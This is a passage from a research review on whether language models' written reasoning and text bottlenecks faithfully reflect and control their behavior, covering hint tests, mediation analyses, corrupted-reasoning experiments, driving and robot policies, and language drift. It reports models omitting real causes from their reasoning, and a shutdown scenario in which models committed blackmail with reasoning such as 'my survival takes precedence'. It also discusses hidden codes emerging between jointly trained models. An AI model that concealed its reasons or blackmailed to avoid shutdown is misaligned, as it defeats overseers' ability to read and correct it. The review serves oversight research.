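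These experiments are about learning, which changes a model's weights. When the student answers the question about animals, its prompt contains no list of numbers. The preference is in the weights, which training on thousands of lists has altered. Nief and colleagues could remove most of it by switching off the learned addition at a single word of the prompt, the name "Qwen". These results don't suggest that a reader with fixed weights, which has only the current text to go on, would start to prefer wolves after reading some numbers.

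The danger is greater for a bottleneck whose reader trains on the writer's output, as in LangPTune and natural language autoencoders. In an autoencoder, the writer and reader also start as copies of the same model, the condition under which Cloud and colleagues saw preferences spread. A preference that entered the reader's weights this way would become a side path. A person could correct the reader's current text, but the reader would still act on what it had learned from earlier texts. Keeping the reader's weights fixed would prevent this, though it would probably reduce performance somewhat, as with PLLB's listener.

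## Do a model's stated reasons govern what it does?

Most current language models write a chain of thought before they act, so there is text between their instructions and their behavior. This text isn't a strict bottleneck, because the model can still see its prompt while it acts, and the same weights produce both the reasoning and the action. But researchers have tested chains of thought far more than purpose-built bottlenecks, and most of their methods would also work on purpose-built ones.

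People who call such a text faithful can mean three different things, and each needs its own test:

1. The text mentions a real cause of the behavior. Researchers add a cause to the prompt, such as a hint about the answer, confirm that it changes the behavior, and look for it in the text.
2. The text mentions all the causes. Nobody can list every possible cause, so researchers hold the text fixed, change something else, and see whether the behavior still changes.
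3. The behavior depends on the text. Researchers delete, corrupt or replace part of the text and see whether the behavior changes.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026, first released in 2025) requires a text to pass all three tests, and to describe correctly how the causes combined, to count as an explanation. An auditor looking for a wrong goal often doesn't need a text to meet this full standard, but does need to know which tests a system has passed.

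### One booking, three tests

Suppose a travel assistant has to book flight X or flight Y. X is slightly cheaper, and a line in the prompt notes that its airline pays the company a commission. The assistant writes that X is cheaper and leaves at a good time, then books X. To find out what part the commission played, a researcher runs the assistant with and without that line, then makes it act on reasoning it wrote under the other prompt. With made-up numbers, the results are:

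| Commission line in the prompt? | Reasoning the assistant acts on | Books X |
|---|---|---|
| No | Written without the line | 30% |
| Yes | Written without the line | 40% |
| No | Written with the line | 75% |
| Yes | Written with the line | 85% |

The first and last rows are ordinary runs. The commission raises bookings of X from 30% to 85%, so it is a cause, and a text that leaves it out fails the first test. The same text could pass that test for price if raising X's fare makes the assistant book Y.

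The reasoning is the same in the first two rows, but the commission line still adds 10 points, so the written reasoning is incomplete. Behavior does depend on it, because changing only the reasoning between the first and third rows adds 45 points. The written reasoning therefore controls most of the choice, even though it omits the main reason for it.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, use the same two comparisons to measure mediation:

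Direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

Indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Here x is the plain prompt, x_h is the prompt with the added influence, c and c_h are the reasoning the model writes under each, and p is the probability of the behavior the influence favors. In the example, the direct effect is 10 percentage points and the indirect effect is 45.

The tests can also disagree the other way, when the written reasoning mentions a real cause of the choice but has no effect on it. For example, another assistant might write that it is booking X for the commission, and still book X after the researcher replaces its reasoning with an argument for Y.

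A direct effect is a side path around the text. The indirect effect is harder to classify, because the assistant is acting on the plain meaning of its text, that X is the better flight. If the direct effect were zero, the text could meet both formal conditions on a bottleneck and a reader would still learn nothing about the commission, because the commission influenced which arguments the assistant wrote down.

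### The first experiments

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023. They biased models toward particular answers, for instance by showing them sample questions whose answer was always the same option. The models justified the biased answers without mentioning the bias.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested instead whether a large model's answers depended on its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning short after each sentence and asked for the answer. On three sets of school science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time, while on algebra problems it did so more than 60% of the time. When they inserted mistakes into the reasoning, the tasks ranked in almost the same order. The model could already answer 82% to 96% of the science questions without reasoning, but only 28% of the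 algebra problems, so it seems to have relied on its reasoning where it needed to. One set of logic questions doesn't fit this pattern, because reasoning raised accuracy by only a percentage point but the answers depended on it more than in any other task except algebra.

*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) repeated the hint test on models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The researchers limit their conclusion to tasks that don't require reasoning. The models mentioned hints less often as the questions became more complex, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*.

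Later models acknowledge hints more often in their reasoning, but not in their final answers. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, collected 10,506 cases in which 12 open-weight reasoning models followed a misleading hint. The answer didn't mention the hint in more than half of these cases, and in 11.8% the reasoning didn't mention it either. Models acknowledged the hint in both places in 58.8% of cases where it was a professor's opinion, but only in the reasoning in 62.7% of cases where it involved something unethical.

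### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that omitting a hint doesn't by itself make a text unfaithful. A model's computation is spread across a large network, and a few sentences can't include all of it. They call a text incomplete if everything it says is accurate but it leaves something out. They would reserve "unfaithful" for a text that misdescribes how the model reached its answer.

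One study tested three small models on three sets of questions with three kinds of hint: a Stanford professor's opinion, the answer in the prompt's metadata, and black squares marking the suggested option. By the usual hint test, at least 80% of the reasoning was unfaithful in every setting. Yet replacing that reasoning with three dots changed the answer more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in the setting with the largest effect. Some of the reasoning that failed the hint test therefore passed this one, although 40% of the answers stayed the same even in that setting.

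To separate incompleteness from unfaithfulness, Zaman and Srivastava took 128 samples for each question. Let n be the number of samples that follow the hint and c the number of those that also mention it. Their measure is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over questions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. It is the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen samples mentions the hint. If 10 of 100 samples mention it, faithful@1 is 0.10 and faithful@16 is about 0.84.

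When the hint was the professor's opinion, faithful@16 came close to 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B and stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. When the hint was metadata or black squares, taking more samples made little difference for these three models. More samples helped with all three hints for Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many of the explanations that leave out the professor are merely incomplete.

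They discuss the objection that the measure may pick out the few occasions when a model happens to be faithful. They reply that the curve rises steadily for one hint and stays flat for the others, which random faithfulness would not produce. This isn't a strong reply, because the measure can't fall as k grows and rises whenever some samples mention the hint, so a hint that the samples almost never mention would give a flat curve anyway. The result is more useful as practical advice. An auditor who reads 16 chains of thought for the same decision may find a cause that 14 of them leave out, but some kinds of influence will stay hidden however many the auditor reads.

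The mediation results are better evidence that reasoning can omit a hint and still affect the answer. When the hint was the professor's opinion, Zaman and Srivastava found a clear indirect effect through reasoning that didn't mention it, for every model and question set. This effect was often about as large as the direct effect. When the metadata gave away the answer, the direct effect generally dominated, as it would if the model took the answer from the prompt and then justified it. With black squares, the indirect effect generally dominated.

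Hint test results also depend on the scoring method. Zaman and Srivastava used a language model to decide whether the reasoning mentioned a hint. Compared with their own annotations, the model found only 31% of the real mentions, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. The results of their other faithfulness tests held when they kept only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, cite another study in which measured faithfulness on the same data was 74.4% with keyword matching and 69.7% with a language model as judge. Switching between these methods reversed some rankings.

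### How an unmentioned cause gets into the reasoning

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, traced how a hint changes reasoning that never mentions it. They chose 40 exam questions on which a professor's wrong suggestion made a DeepSeek model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give that answer. For each question, they took one chain of thought that followed the suggestion without mentioning it. They then gave the model the question without the suggestion, added the first few sentences of that reasoning, and had it complete the rest 100 times.

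The more of the reasoning Macar and colleagues supplied, the more often the model reached the suggested answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The model also used the word "Wait", which often signals a change of mind, 30% less often when it had seen a hint. They call this nudged reasoning, a real line of thought that leads to the answer but in which the hint has biased many small choices. A person checking for a lie might therefore not find one.

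They saw a similar pattern when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates whose résumés were identical except for the name. Models almost never mention ethnicity or gender in such decisions. But differences in the remarks Qwen3-8B did make, such as calling a candidate overqualified, statistically accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap between Black women and white men. The result was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés.

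Another way to check whether a model's stated reasons are complete is to examine its internal activations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used sparse autoencoders to find internal features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning. Removing these shared features sharply lowered the probability of the answer, while removing random features had almost no effect. In a case study, the influential features didn't always appear in the written reasoning, much as some models' suspicion of being tested showed up only in their activations.

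### When an answer depends on the reasoning

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested whether a model follows its own reasoning when that reasoning is wrong. They took a correct chain of thought, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model could ignore the bad step, openly correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model gave a wrong answer, with its ordinary accuracy on the task in parentheses.

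| Task | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 3.9% (86.5%) | 12.4% (55.3%) | 5.1% (38.5%) |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 2.7% (52.4%) |
| Hard reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard) | 40.9% (57.9%) | 65.5% (40.1%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

For Gemma and Llama, the written steps mattered more on tasks the model found harder. The DeepSeek model, which learned from a model trained to reason, followed bad steps much less often. On the exam questions, which all had the same format, Gemma's rate of following bad steps ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for a subject called global facts.

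In their main experiment, Jia and Mu changed numbers only in the math problems and inserted false statements in every other task, so they ran the missing combinations of edit type and difficulty. Changing numbers misled Gemma in 3.9% of cases on grade-school problems and 64.5% on hard multi-step arithmetic. False statements misled it in 6.5% and 18.6% of cases, respectively. Across all the data, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation their statistical model could explain. That figure understates the importance of the type of edit, which made a difference of 46 points on the hard arithmetic, where a corrupted number enters the next calculation directly but a false statement is easier to work around.

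Some of the difference between tasks comes from scoring errors. Two people checked a random sample and found that Gemma had followed the bad step in 24% of the hard puzzles, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. They found 15% for exam questions and none for grade-school math, so the order of the tasks stayed the same.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, got a very different result with the same model and task. They also corrupted one step and deleted the rest, but measured the model's confidence in the right answer without letting it continue. On grade-school math, Llama-3.1-8B lost more than 96% of its standardized confidence margin, whereas in Jia and Mu's experiment it usually recovered. The model evidently needs some correct working to answer immediately, but it can redo that working if allowed to continue.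 An auditor who edits a text should therefore let the system continue afterward, as it would in use.

Ye and colleagues also found a case where reasoning hindered a model. On a set of logic problems, Gemma-2-9B was right 99% of the time, and corrupting its reasoning made it more confident in the right answer.

### Editing words and editing activations

When editing a written reasoning step changes a model's answer, the model may just be responding to the new sentence, and may not have relied on the original in the same way. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tried to distinguish these possibilities using chains of two to six lookups among invented words, which the models couldn't have memorized. They left the written step unchanged and replaced the model's activations at that point with activations from a run in which the step named something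 else. They counted a success only if the model then gave the exact answer that the other name implied.

For Qwen3-4B, swapping activations worked for 76.9% of the steps, while editing the words worked for 88.2%. The gap was about 20 points on problems with two lookups and 7 points on problems with six. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much a model uses its reasoning, especially on easy problems. But swapping activations also has limits, since it worked only 83% of the time on the underlying fact in the prompt, which the model had to use. The text-edit result also matters more to someone who plans to correct a system by rewriting its text, because they will be making that kind of edit.

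The smaller Qwen3-1.7B seems to contradict Jia and Mu, because its activation score fell from 68.4% with two lookups to 29.7% with six. This may be partly because Jia and Mu counted any wrong answer as following the bad step, even if the model was just confused, whereas here the model had to reach one particular answer. Qwen3-4B stayed between 75% and 79% at every length. This fits the idea that what matters is whether the model needs its text, since a model can't look up invented words from memory.

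All three of these studies kept only problems that the model had originally answered correctly. Pan and Pan show how much this can distort a score. Let A be 1 if the model responds properly to an edit and C be 1 if its original answer was right. The score on correctly answered problems exceeds the score on all problems by

Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

where the covariance, Cov(A, C), is positive if the two tend to go together. With GLM-5.3 on arithmetic problems, the score was 58.1% for correctly answered problems and 50.7% for all of them. The gap was positive for all four models they tested that made mistakes, but clearly above zero for only two.

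The edits changed a number in the problem, not in the model's reasoning, so the score partly measures arithmetic skill, which would tend to go with correct answers. The formula holds regardless. Because it divides by the model's accuracy, the distortion could be larger on hard tasks and exaggerate the effect of difficulty. A bias of about 7 points would not explain the 37-point gap between Gemma's easiest and hardest tasks, but it is a reason not to treat the individual percentages as exact.

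### Which steps matter

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much a reasoning step mattered without editing any text. They had a model finish its reasoning 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it, and compared how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry solution, a remark that the setup might contain a mistake made no difference, but a similar remark about the position of one point raised the rate from about 52% to 94%.

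Such steps are rare. In one small model's solutions to math problems, only about 2% of steps changed the rate by a clear margin. Language models did poorly when asked to identify these steps. Models trained to find them did much better on wrong answers but still did badly on right ones. People had similar trouble in Levy and colleagues' study.

Du and colleagues also applied their measure to a hint test. Without a hint, 58% of a model's responses to moral questions contained at least one step that mattered. With a hint, only 15% did, because the model was nearly certain of its answer from the start. In those cases, even a sentence that mentioned the hint had no measurable effect on the answer.

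A step can be necessary and still score zero on this measure. If a model would write the same calculation every time, including it doesn't change any probabilities, even though corrupting it might make the answer wrong. The same could be true of a sentence stating a goal, so a low score doesn't show that the system ignores the goal.

### What this means for goals

A researcher can add or remove a hint in a prompt, but a learned goal is in the weights. The closest equivalent is to train two agents with different goals, such as the coin-seeker and the end-seeker in CoinRun, and swap their texts. This is the flight experiment with two agents instead of two prompts.

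Results on task difficulty give reason to doubt that a model's stated reasons govern what it does. Models rely on written reasoning mainly when they couldn't reach the answer without it. An agent may need to reason to get past an obstacle, but it doesn't need to reason to prefer going right. Its chain of thought could therefore be essential to its plan while the goal stated there has no effect on its behavior.

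Macar and colleagues tested this in the blackmail scenario, where the model faces shutdown. They took reasoning that had led four models to commit blackmail, removed one sentence at a time and let the model finish. Models often bring back a deleted idea, so the researchers kept removing it until it stayed out. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" were the easiest to keep out, and removing them hardly changed what the models did. Removing sentences that laid out the plan, such as one proposing an email about the executive's affair, had more effect.

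A person reading that reasoning would probably have concluded that the model blackmailed someone to save itself. The experiment gives little support to that conclusion, though Macar and colleagues say it doesn't settle whether the models have a self-preservation motive. An unstated motive could also influence which plans the model considers, just as the professor's suggestion influenced which arguments it wrote.

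Other experiments by Macar and colleagues raise a problem for correcting a goal by rewriting it. The researchers inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt or raising ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences had effects near zero, and the models often ignored or soon overrode them. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. Macar and colleagues conclude that handwritten edits understate how much reasoning matters. But a person who corrects a goal will usually do it by hand, so the result for handwritten sentences may be the relevant one.

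*The belief-action gap in language model agents* found that handwritten edits worked far better in a grid world. Each edit added a sentence saying that the agent's second-favorite move was the right one. This changed the agent's preferred move every time when the probability of its eventual move was below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was 0.95 or more. The added sentences named a move, and the agent had to choose immediately. A statement of a goal specifies the action less directly, and the agent has time to reason its way back to what it would have done anyway.

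*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) reports that agents in a social simulation carried out their stated decisions, but those decisions often did not follow from their reasoning. The measured mismatch between stated and actual decisions varied about tenfold depending on the method used to extract the decision from the text. In three cases in the grid world, the agent correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but walked into it anyway. Checking that an agent does what it says it will do next is therefore not enough to show that it is pursuing its stated goal.

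An edit near the end of the grid-world agent's reasoning may also come too late to change its move. The agent's preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. Where the text contained an explicit commitment to a move, the preference had usually settled hundreds of tokens before that commitment.

A direct test is to change only the stated goal, let the system reason and act from the new one, and see what it does. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a comparable standard for driving systems, in which overwriting "lane keeping" with "turn right" must produce a right turn. For a goal, the test also needs a situation where the old and new wording require different actions, such as a CoinRun level with the coin moved.

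## Which designs make behavior depend on the text?

When researchers edit free-form reasoning, they often can't tell what the new text implies. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, avoided this problem by choosing tasks in which a written intermediate result determines the correct final answer. To grade a chemistry answer, for example, a model marks six to eight rubric entries true or false, and a fixed rule converts the entries into a score. If someone flips an entry, only one new score is correct.

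They tested 12 open models with 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters. They first checked whether each model's answer matched what it had written. Then they edited the writing to correct or introduce a mistake and gave it back to the model with the original problem. The table shows averages across all the models.

| Task | What the model writes first | Answer matches the text before the edit | Answer matches both before and after |
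|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | A marked rubric | 63% | 46% |
| Checking factual claims | Answers to yes-or-no questions | 70% | 46% |
| Checking statements against tables | A query | 29% | 22% |
| Predicting a program's output | The value of each variable, step by step | 46% | 23% |

Somov and colleagues conclude that models agree with their own structures but often fail to follow edited ones. The agreement holds mainly for grading and fact-checking, and whether a model follows edits depends on whether it needs the text. The largest model's answer matched its own program trace 74% of the time but matched both the original and the edited trace only 16% of the time, probably because the model could work out the output from the code in its prompt. In grading, where it needed the rubric to compute a score, the figures were 83% and 70%.

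Models generally followed edits that introduced errors more often than edits that corrected them. This is discouraging for an overseer, who would be making corrections. But the researchers could correct only problems where a model had already made a mistake, and those problems may have been harder.

Telling models to treat the edited text as authoritative had mixed effects. Training them to prefer answers that followed the edits worked better, raising one 8-billion-parameter model from 52% to 73% on grading. On fact-checking, the same training raised that model's agreement with its own unedited text from 72% to 93%, but its score for matching both the unedited and edited versions fell from 31% to 29%. Checking only unedited text would therefore have made the training look much more successful than it was.

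The most effective change was to have the model pass its structure to an external program that computed the answer. Across eight models and four tasks, the gap between the two measures mostly fell below 3 percentage points, although two small models still had gaps of 18 and 26 points on grading. The program does the calculation, which some models did poorly, and it doesn't receive the original problem, so it can compute the answer only from the structure. The experiment doesn't separate these two benefits. The model can still pass the program something other than the text a person approved. A designer could prevent this by having the program read the approved text directly.

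### Hiding the question

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, closed the side path without an external program. Their model reads a question and writes 50 to 150 tokens of reasoning. They then remove the question, and the same model has to answer from the reasoning alone. The reward is

ln π(answer | reasoning) − ln π′(answer | reasoning′)

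Here π is the model in training, π′ is the original model, and reasoning′ is what the original model wrote for the same question. The reward rises as the new reasoning makes the correct answer more likely. As in LangPTune, a KL penalty keeps the writing close to the original model's.

To measure the cost, they trained a second version that could still see the question when it answered.

| Task | Before training | Question visible | Question hidden |
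|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% |
| Short math problems (SVAMP) | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% |

Hiding the question lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on average, with most of the loss on the exam questions and grade-school math. Damaging the reasoning lowered accuracy by an average of 8.9 points more when the question was hidden than when it was visible. This difference was 25 points on the science questions and almost zero on addition, because both versions already depended on their written sums there.

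Viteri and colleagues say only that the reasoning is sufficient to produce the answer. The model could still reach its answer while reading the question and then write a justification that leads to it. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) give a reason to take this possibility seriously in *Therefore I am. I Think*. Before a model had written any reasoning, they could sometimes predict from its activations whether it would call a tool. When they changed those activations and the decision flipped, the reasoning often rationalized the new choice. So even when hiding the question makes the answer depend on the text, the text may not give the real reason for the answer.

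### Separate contexts and solvers

An earlier approach restricted what the model could see at each step. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan and colleagues had a model break a question into subquestions and answer each in a separate context, which gives a suggestion in the original question less chance to influence every step. On four tasks with one model, this produced the most faithful reasoning of the methods they compared but the least accurate answers. Answering the subquestions in a single context scored in between on both measures.

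Lyu and colleagues introduced Faithful Chain-of-Thought in 2023. According to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), a language model translates the question into a formal language, such as Python or the planning language PDDL, and a separate stage solves the translated problem. *Logic-LM* (2023) applies the same two stages to logic problems and guarantees faithful reasoning as long as the translation is correct.

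The solver adds no preferences or habits of its own, and it ignores comments and the choice of variable names, much as hard concepts discard everything except yes or no. But the guarantee covers only the step from program to answer. A translator could work out the answer itself and write a one-line program that prints it, and the solver would run it.

Translation errors are the main drawback. *SymbolLKG* (2026) sends the solver's error messages back to the language model until the code runs, which fixes broken code but not code that encodes the wrong problem. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) relaxes the logic when the translation contains errors or the problem has no unique answer. This makes the system more robust but presumably weakens the guarantee.

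### Robots and cars that write plans

Robots and self-driving cars can't hand everything to a solver, because they have to respond to camera images. Many now use vision-language-action models, which turn images and text into movements. Some of these models write their reasoning first, and developers often present that reasoning as a way for people to inspect and correct the plan.

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, tested this with DeepThinkVLA, a robot policy that writes new reasoning before every ten movements. They swapped object names in the instruction, the reasoning or both in ten simulated tabletop tasks. For example, "Turn on the stove" could become "turn on the cream cheese box". Each condition had 600 runs.

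| Instruction | Reasoning the robot acts on | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Its own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Its own, with object names swapped | 76.5% |
| Wrong object | Its own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong object | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

Correct reasoning restored more than half of the success lost to the wrong instruction, so the text does affect the robot's behavior. Before the test, Trinh and colleagues had predicted that correct reasoning would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of the normal rate, but it remained 38 points below. The action module also reads the instruction directly, so the instruction can influence actions without going through the reasoning. The conflict between the instruction and the reasoning may also have lowered success.

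*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less encouraging result with the same policy. Over 100 simulated runs, the policy succeeded 86% of the time with its own reasoning, 89% with correct reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with none, and these differences are small enough to be due to chance. When the policy wrote in its reasoning that it would grasp or release something, the gripper did so only 9.0% of the time and did the opposite 14.9% of the time. The robot had a correct instruction in all these runs, so it could often succeed without the reasoning. Trinh and colleagues found their largest effect when the instruction was wrong and only the reasoning contained the right goal.

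Results for driving are also mixed. Karnik and colleagues trained a separate model to steer the reasoning of Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model whose weights they left unchanged. In 300 difficult simulated scenes, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. In one example, the car was turning left and its arrow was yellow, but the original reasoning was to accelerate because the light for going straight was green. With corrected reasoning, the car slowed toward a stop.

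Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the reasoning of four driving models and subtracted the effect of paraphrasing alone. Even in Alpamayo 1.5, the most responsive of the four, changing the stated decision moved the planned path at most 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. AutoVLA and ORION responded more when their text was removed or replaced with filler than when its meaning was changed.

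Manalu and colleagues also checked whether each model's path matched its unedited reasoning. AutoVLA went to the side given in its reasoning in 187 of 202 scenes, and Alpamayo 1.5 did so in 71 of 155. Some of Alpamayo's reasoning concerns small nudges around obstacles, so a bend in the road could explain some of the mismatches. AutoVLA's text matched its path more often, yet editing that text barely affected the path. Checking whether a car's path matches its text is therefore a poor substitute for editing the text to see whether the path changes.

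Inputs other than the reasoning can control the car. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) reports that removing the record of a car's recent motion shifted its planned progress along the road about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did, and that swapping the reasoning had even less effect. In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), researchers slightly changed the sideways position given in a driving model's other text inputs. The model's reasoning stayed correct, but its planned path became highly unsafe.

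A stronger dependence on text can also make driving worse. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced a model's reasoning with incorrect reasoning, and the model's navigation score (F1, which combines precision and recall) fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. They then trained models to choose an action first and explain it afterward. These models did better in both driving and robot manipulation than models that reasoned first. The training differed too, so the order may not be the only cause. Still, developers who want the best performance have a reason to make models choose the action first, which means the text can't control it.

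### Writers and readers trained together

The text can still carry hidden content after every side path is closed, and training can encourage this. Suppose a writer happens to use "grab" slightly more often than "get" when an agent has learned one particular goal. A reader in training will learn to use the difference if it helps predict the right action. The writer then gets more reward for using the two words consistently, which makes the difference more useful to the reader. Such a code can develop without anyone designing it, and hiding the other inputs increases the pressure to develop one because the text becomes the only way to pass information.

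The KL penalty discourages the writer from using a code, but perhaps not strongly enough. Suppose the original model gives two wordings equal probability, and the writer learns to choose between them to signal one bit. This choice adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the KL divergence. Viteri and colleagues multiply the divergence by 0.1, so the penalty is about 0.07. If the bit identifies which of two equally likely answers is correct, the correct answer's log probability rises by 0.69, ten times the penalty. Their method also rescales rewards during training, so the actual ratio will differ, but the penalty alone evidently doesn't rule out a short code.

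Another argument is that on hard problems the model can't compute the answer until it has written out the reasoning, so it has no answer to encode in advance. This is plausible for arithmetic but doesn't apply to goals, because a writer that describes a learned goal has access to that goal before it writes the first word.

Freezing the reader's weights prevents it from learning a new code. The writer can still find phrases that push the reader toward certain actions, but only by using associations the reader already has. Viteri and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how freezing affects accuracy. When they dropped the part of the training signal that directly improves the model's answers given its reasoning, average accuracy fell from 66.6% to 62.0%, although it rose on grade-school math. The reader still changed during that test because it shared its weights with the writer.

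Replacing the reader with another model tests whether a code has already developed. As Viteri and colleagues trained Llama on grade-school math, its reasoning also became more useful to Mistral, Phi and GPT-2, which hadn't trained with it. They argue that GPT-2 is too small to decode a sophisticated hidden message. This is good evidence that much of the useful content is in ordinary language, but as with LangPTune's film profiles, it can't rule out a little hidden content.

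Designers can also replace the reader permanently. A deployed reader that never trained with the writer can't have learned a code from it, though two language models may share associations from similar training data. Designers can instead freeze the writer. *RoboThink* (2026) trains a robot policy to read feedback from an off-the-shelf agent through a separate channel to the policy's action module. An agent that doesn't train with the policy can't adapt its wording to the policy, but the policy could still learn to exploit regular patterns in how the agent writes.

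### When the reader can see the world

A designer can hide a question from the reader, but a reader that acts in an environment has to see that environment. In CoinRun, for example, the reader has to see the screen, and the screen alone may be enough for it to guess a goal.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, gave six robot policies an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen where ten tasks were possible. All six started moving in all 200 runs, and five completed some task in 30.5% to 94.0% of runs. Each policy favored one or two tasks. A policy like these would have its own goals whenever the text failed to supply one, and a person could not learn those goals by reading the text.

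Two of the policies did follow valid instructions. When Jang and colleagues named a different task from the one the scene was set up for, the policies completed the named task in 92% and 96% of runs. Jang and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on a set of tasks in which each layout goes with a single task. In that work, four policies went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials even when the instruction named another. Trinh and colleagues found a similar pattern in written reasoning. Swapping object names in the reasoning lowered scores by 19.3 points where only language determined the goal, and by 3.2 to 6.2 points in three other sets of tasks.

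A reader trained only on the original CoinRun levels would be in the second situation, because it could earn full reward by running right whatever the text said. Correcting the text would then not change the reader's behavior, even if the reader had no access to the writer's learned preferences. To make the reader's behavior depend on the text, developers have to train it on levels where several goals are possible and only the text determines which one earns reward. The levels need enough variety for the reader to learn to follow written goals in general, but developers don't have to anticipate the confusion between the coin and the wall.

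These designs also need to include texts the reader should not act on. Jang and colleagues trained a policy to stay still when its instruction was empty or meaningless, and it completed no tasks in those cases. But when the instruction named an object that wasn't there, the policy completed some other task 66% to 70% of the time. A CoinRun reader told to collect a missing gem might likewise default to running to the right.

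The reader's memory can also let information about the goal bypass the text. If the reader's input includes its own recent movements, as in the driving models, those movements may reveal the goal it was pursuing before someone changed the text. An auditor should therefore test an edited goal both from the start of a level, with the history cleared, and partway through.

A formal planner would avoid most of these problems. Given the goal "coin collected" and a description of the level, it would look for moves that reach the coin and would have no habit of running right. But somebody would have to supply the game's rules and a detector that turns pixels into objects. The planner could also pursue only goals its formal language can express, whereas the PLLB agents can learn behavior that no rule describes.

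## Does the text stay informative as models are trained and improve?

A text that controls a system's behavior at first may stop doing so as the system is trained and improves. Training on results alone doesn't reward the model that writes the text for being understood by people, so its wording can drift away from ordinary usage. Also, a more capable model can do more before it has to write anything down. Drift is mainly a risk when the writer and reader are trained together. Growing ability matters more for chains of thought, since the model that writes one can still see the problem and may not need the text.

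### Drift in a translation game

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) measured drift with two translation networks. One network, the writer, translated French photo captions into English, and the other, the reader, translated that English into German. Both had first learned from ordinary translations of talks. In further training on the captions, the writer's reward depended only on the probability the reader assigned to the correct German, given the writer's English. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

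| Further training | English message | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Reader only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both, rewarded for the German alone | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with a reward for fluent English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, with rewards for fluency and for matching the photo | 23.65 | 27.87 |

When both networks trained on the German alone, the German score rose by 8 points and the English score fell by more than half. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket, the writer produced "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated the last word five times. The reader still translated this as an older man in black. One trained writer used "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human translation had "child". Nothing in the training data linked the two words, so this meaning must have developed while the networks trained together.

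Training only the reader achieved about three-quarters of that improvement with no drift, which supports freezing the writer. Both versions with constraints on the English produced better German than the version that used a private code.

*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of drift. In structural drift, the grammar erodes, so that "is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?". In semantic drift, words change meaning, as "punk" did. In functional drift, the words lead to unexpected actions, as when an agent agrees to one deal and then makes another. Functional drift would be the hardest to notice in a written goal, because the sentence could still be good English.

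Their remedy works in repeated rounds:

1. Copy the writer and reader, and train the copies together on the task for a short time.
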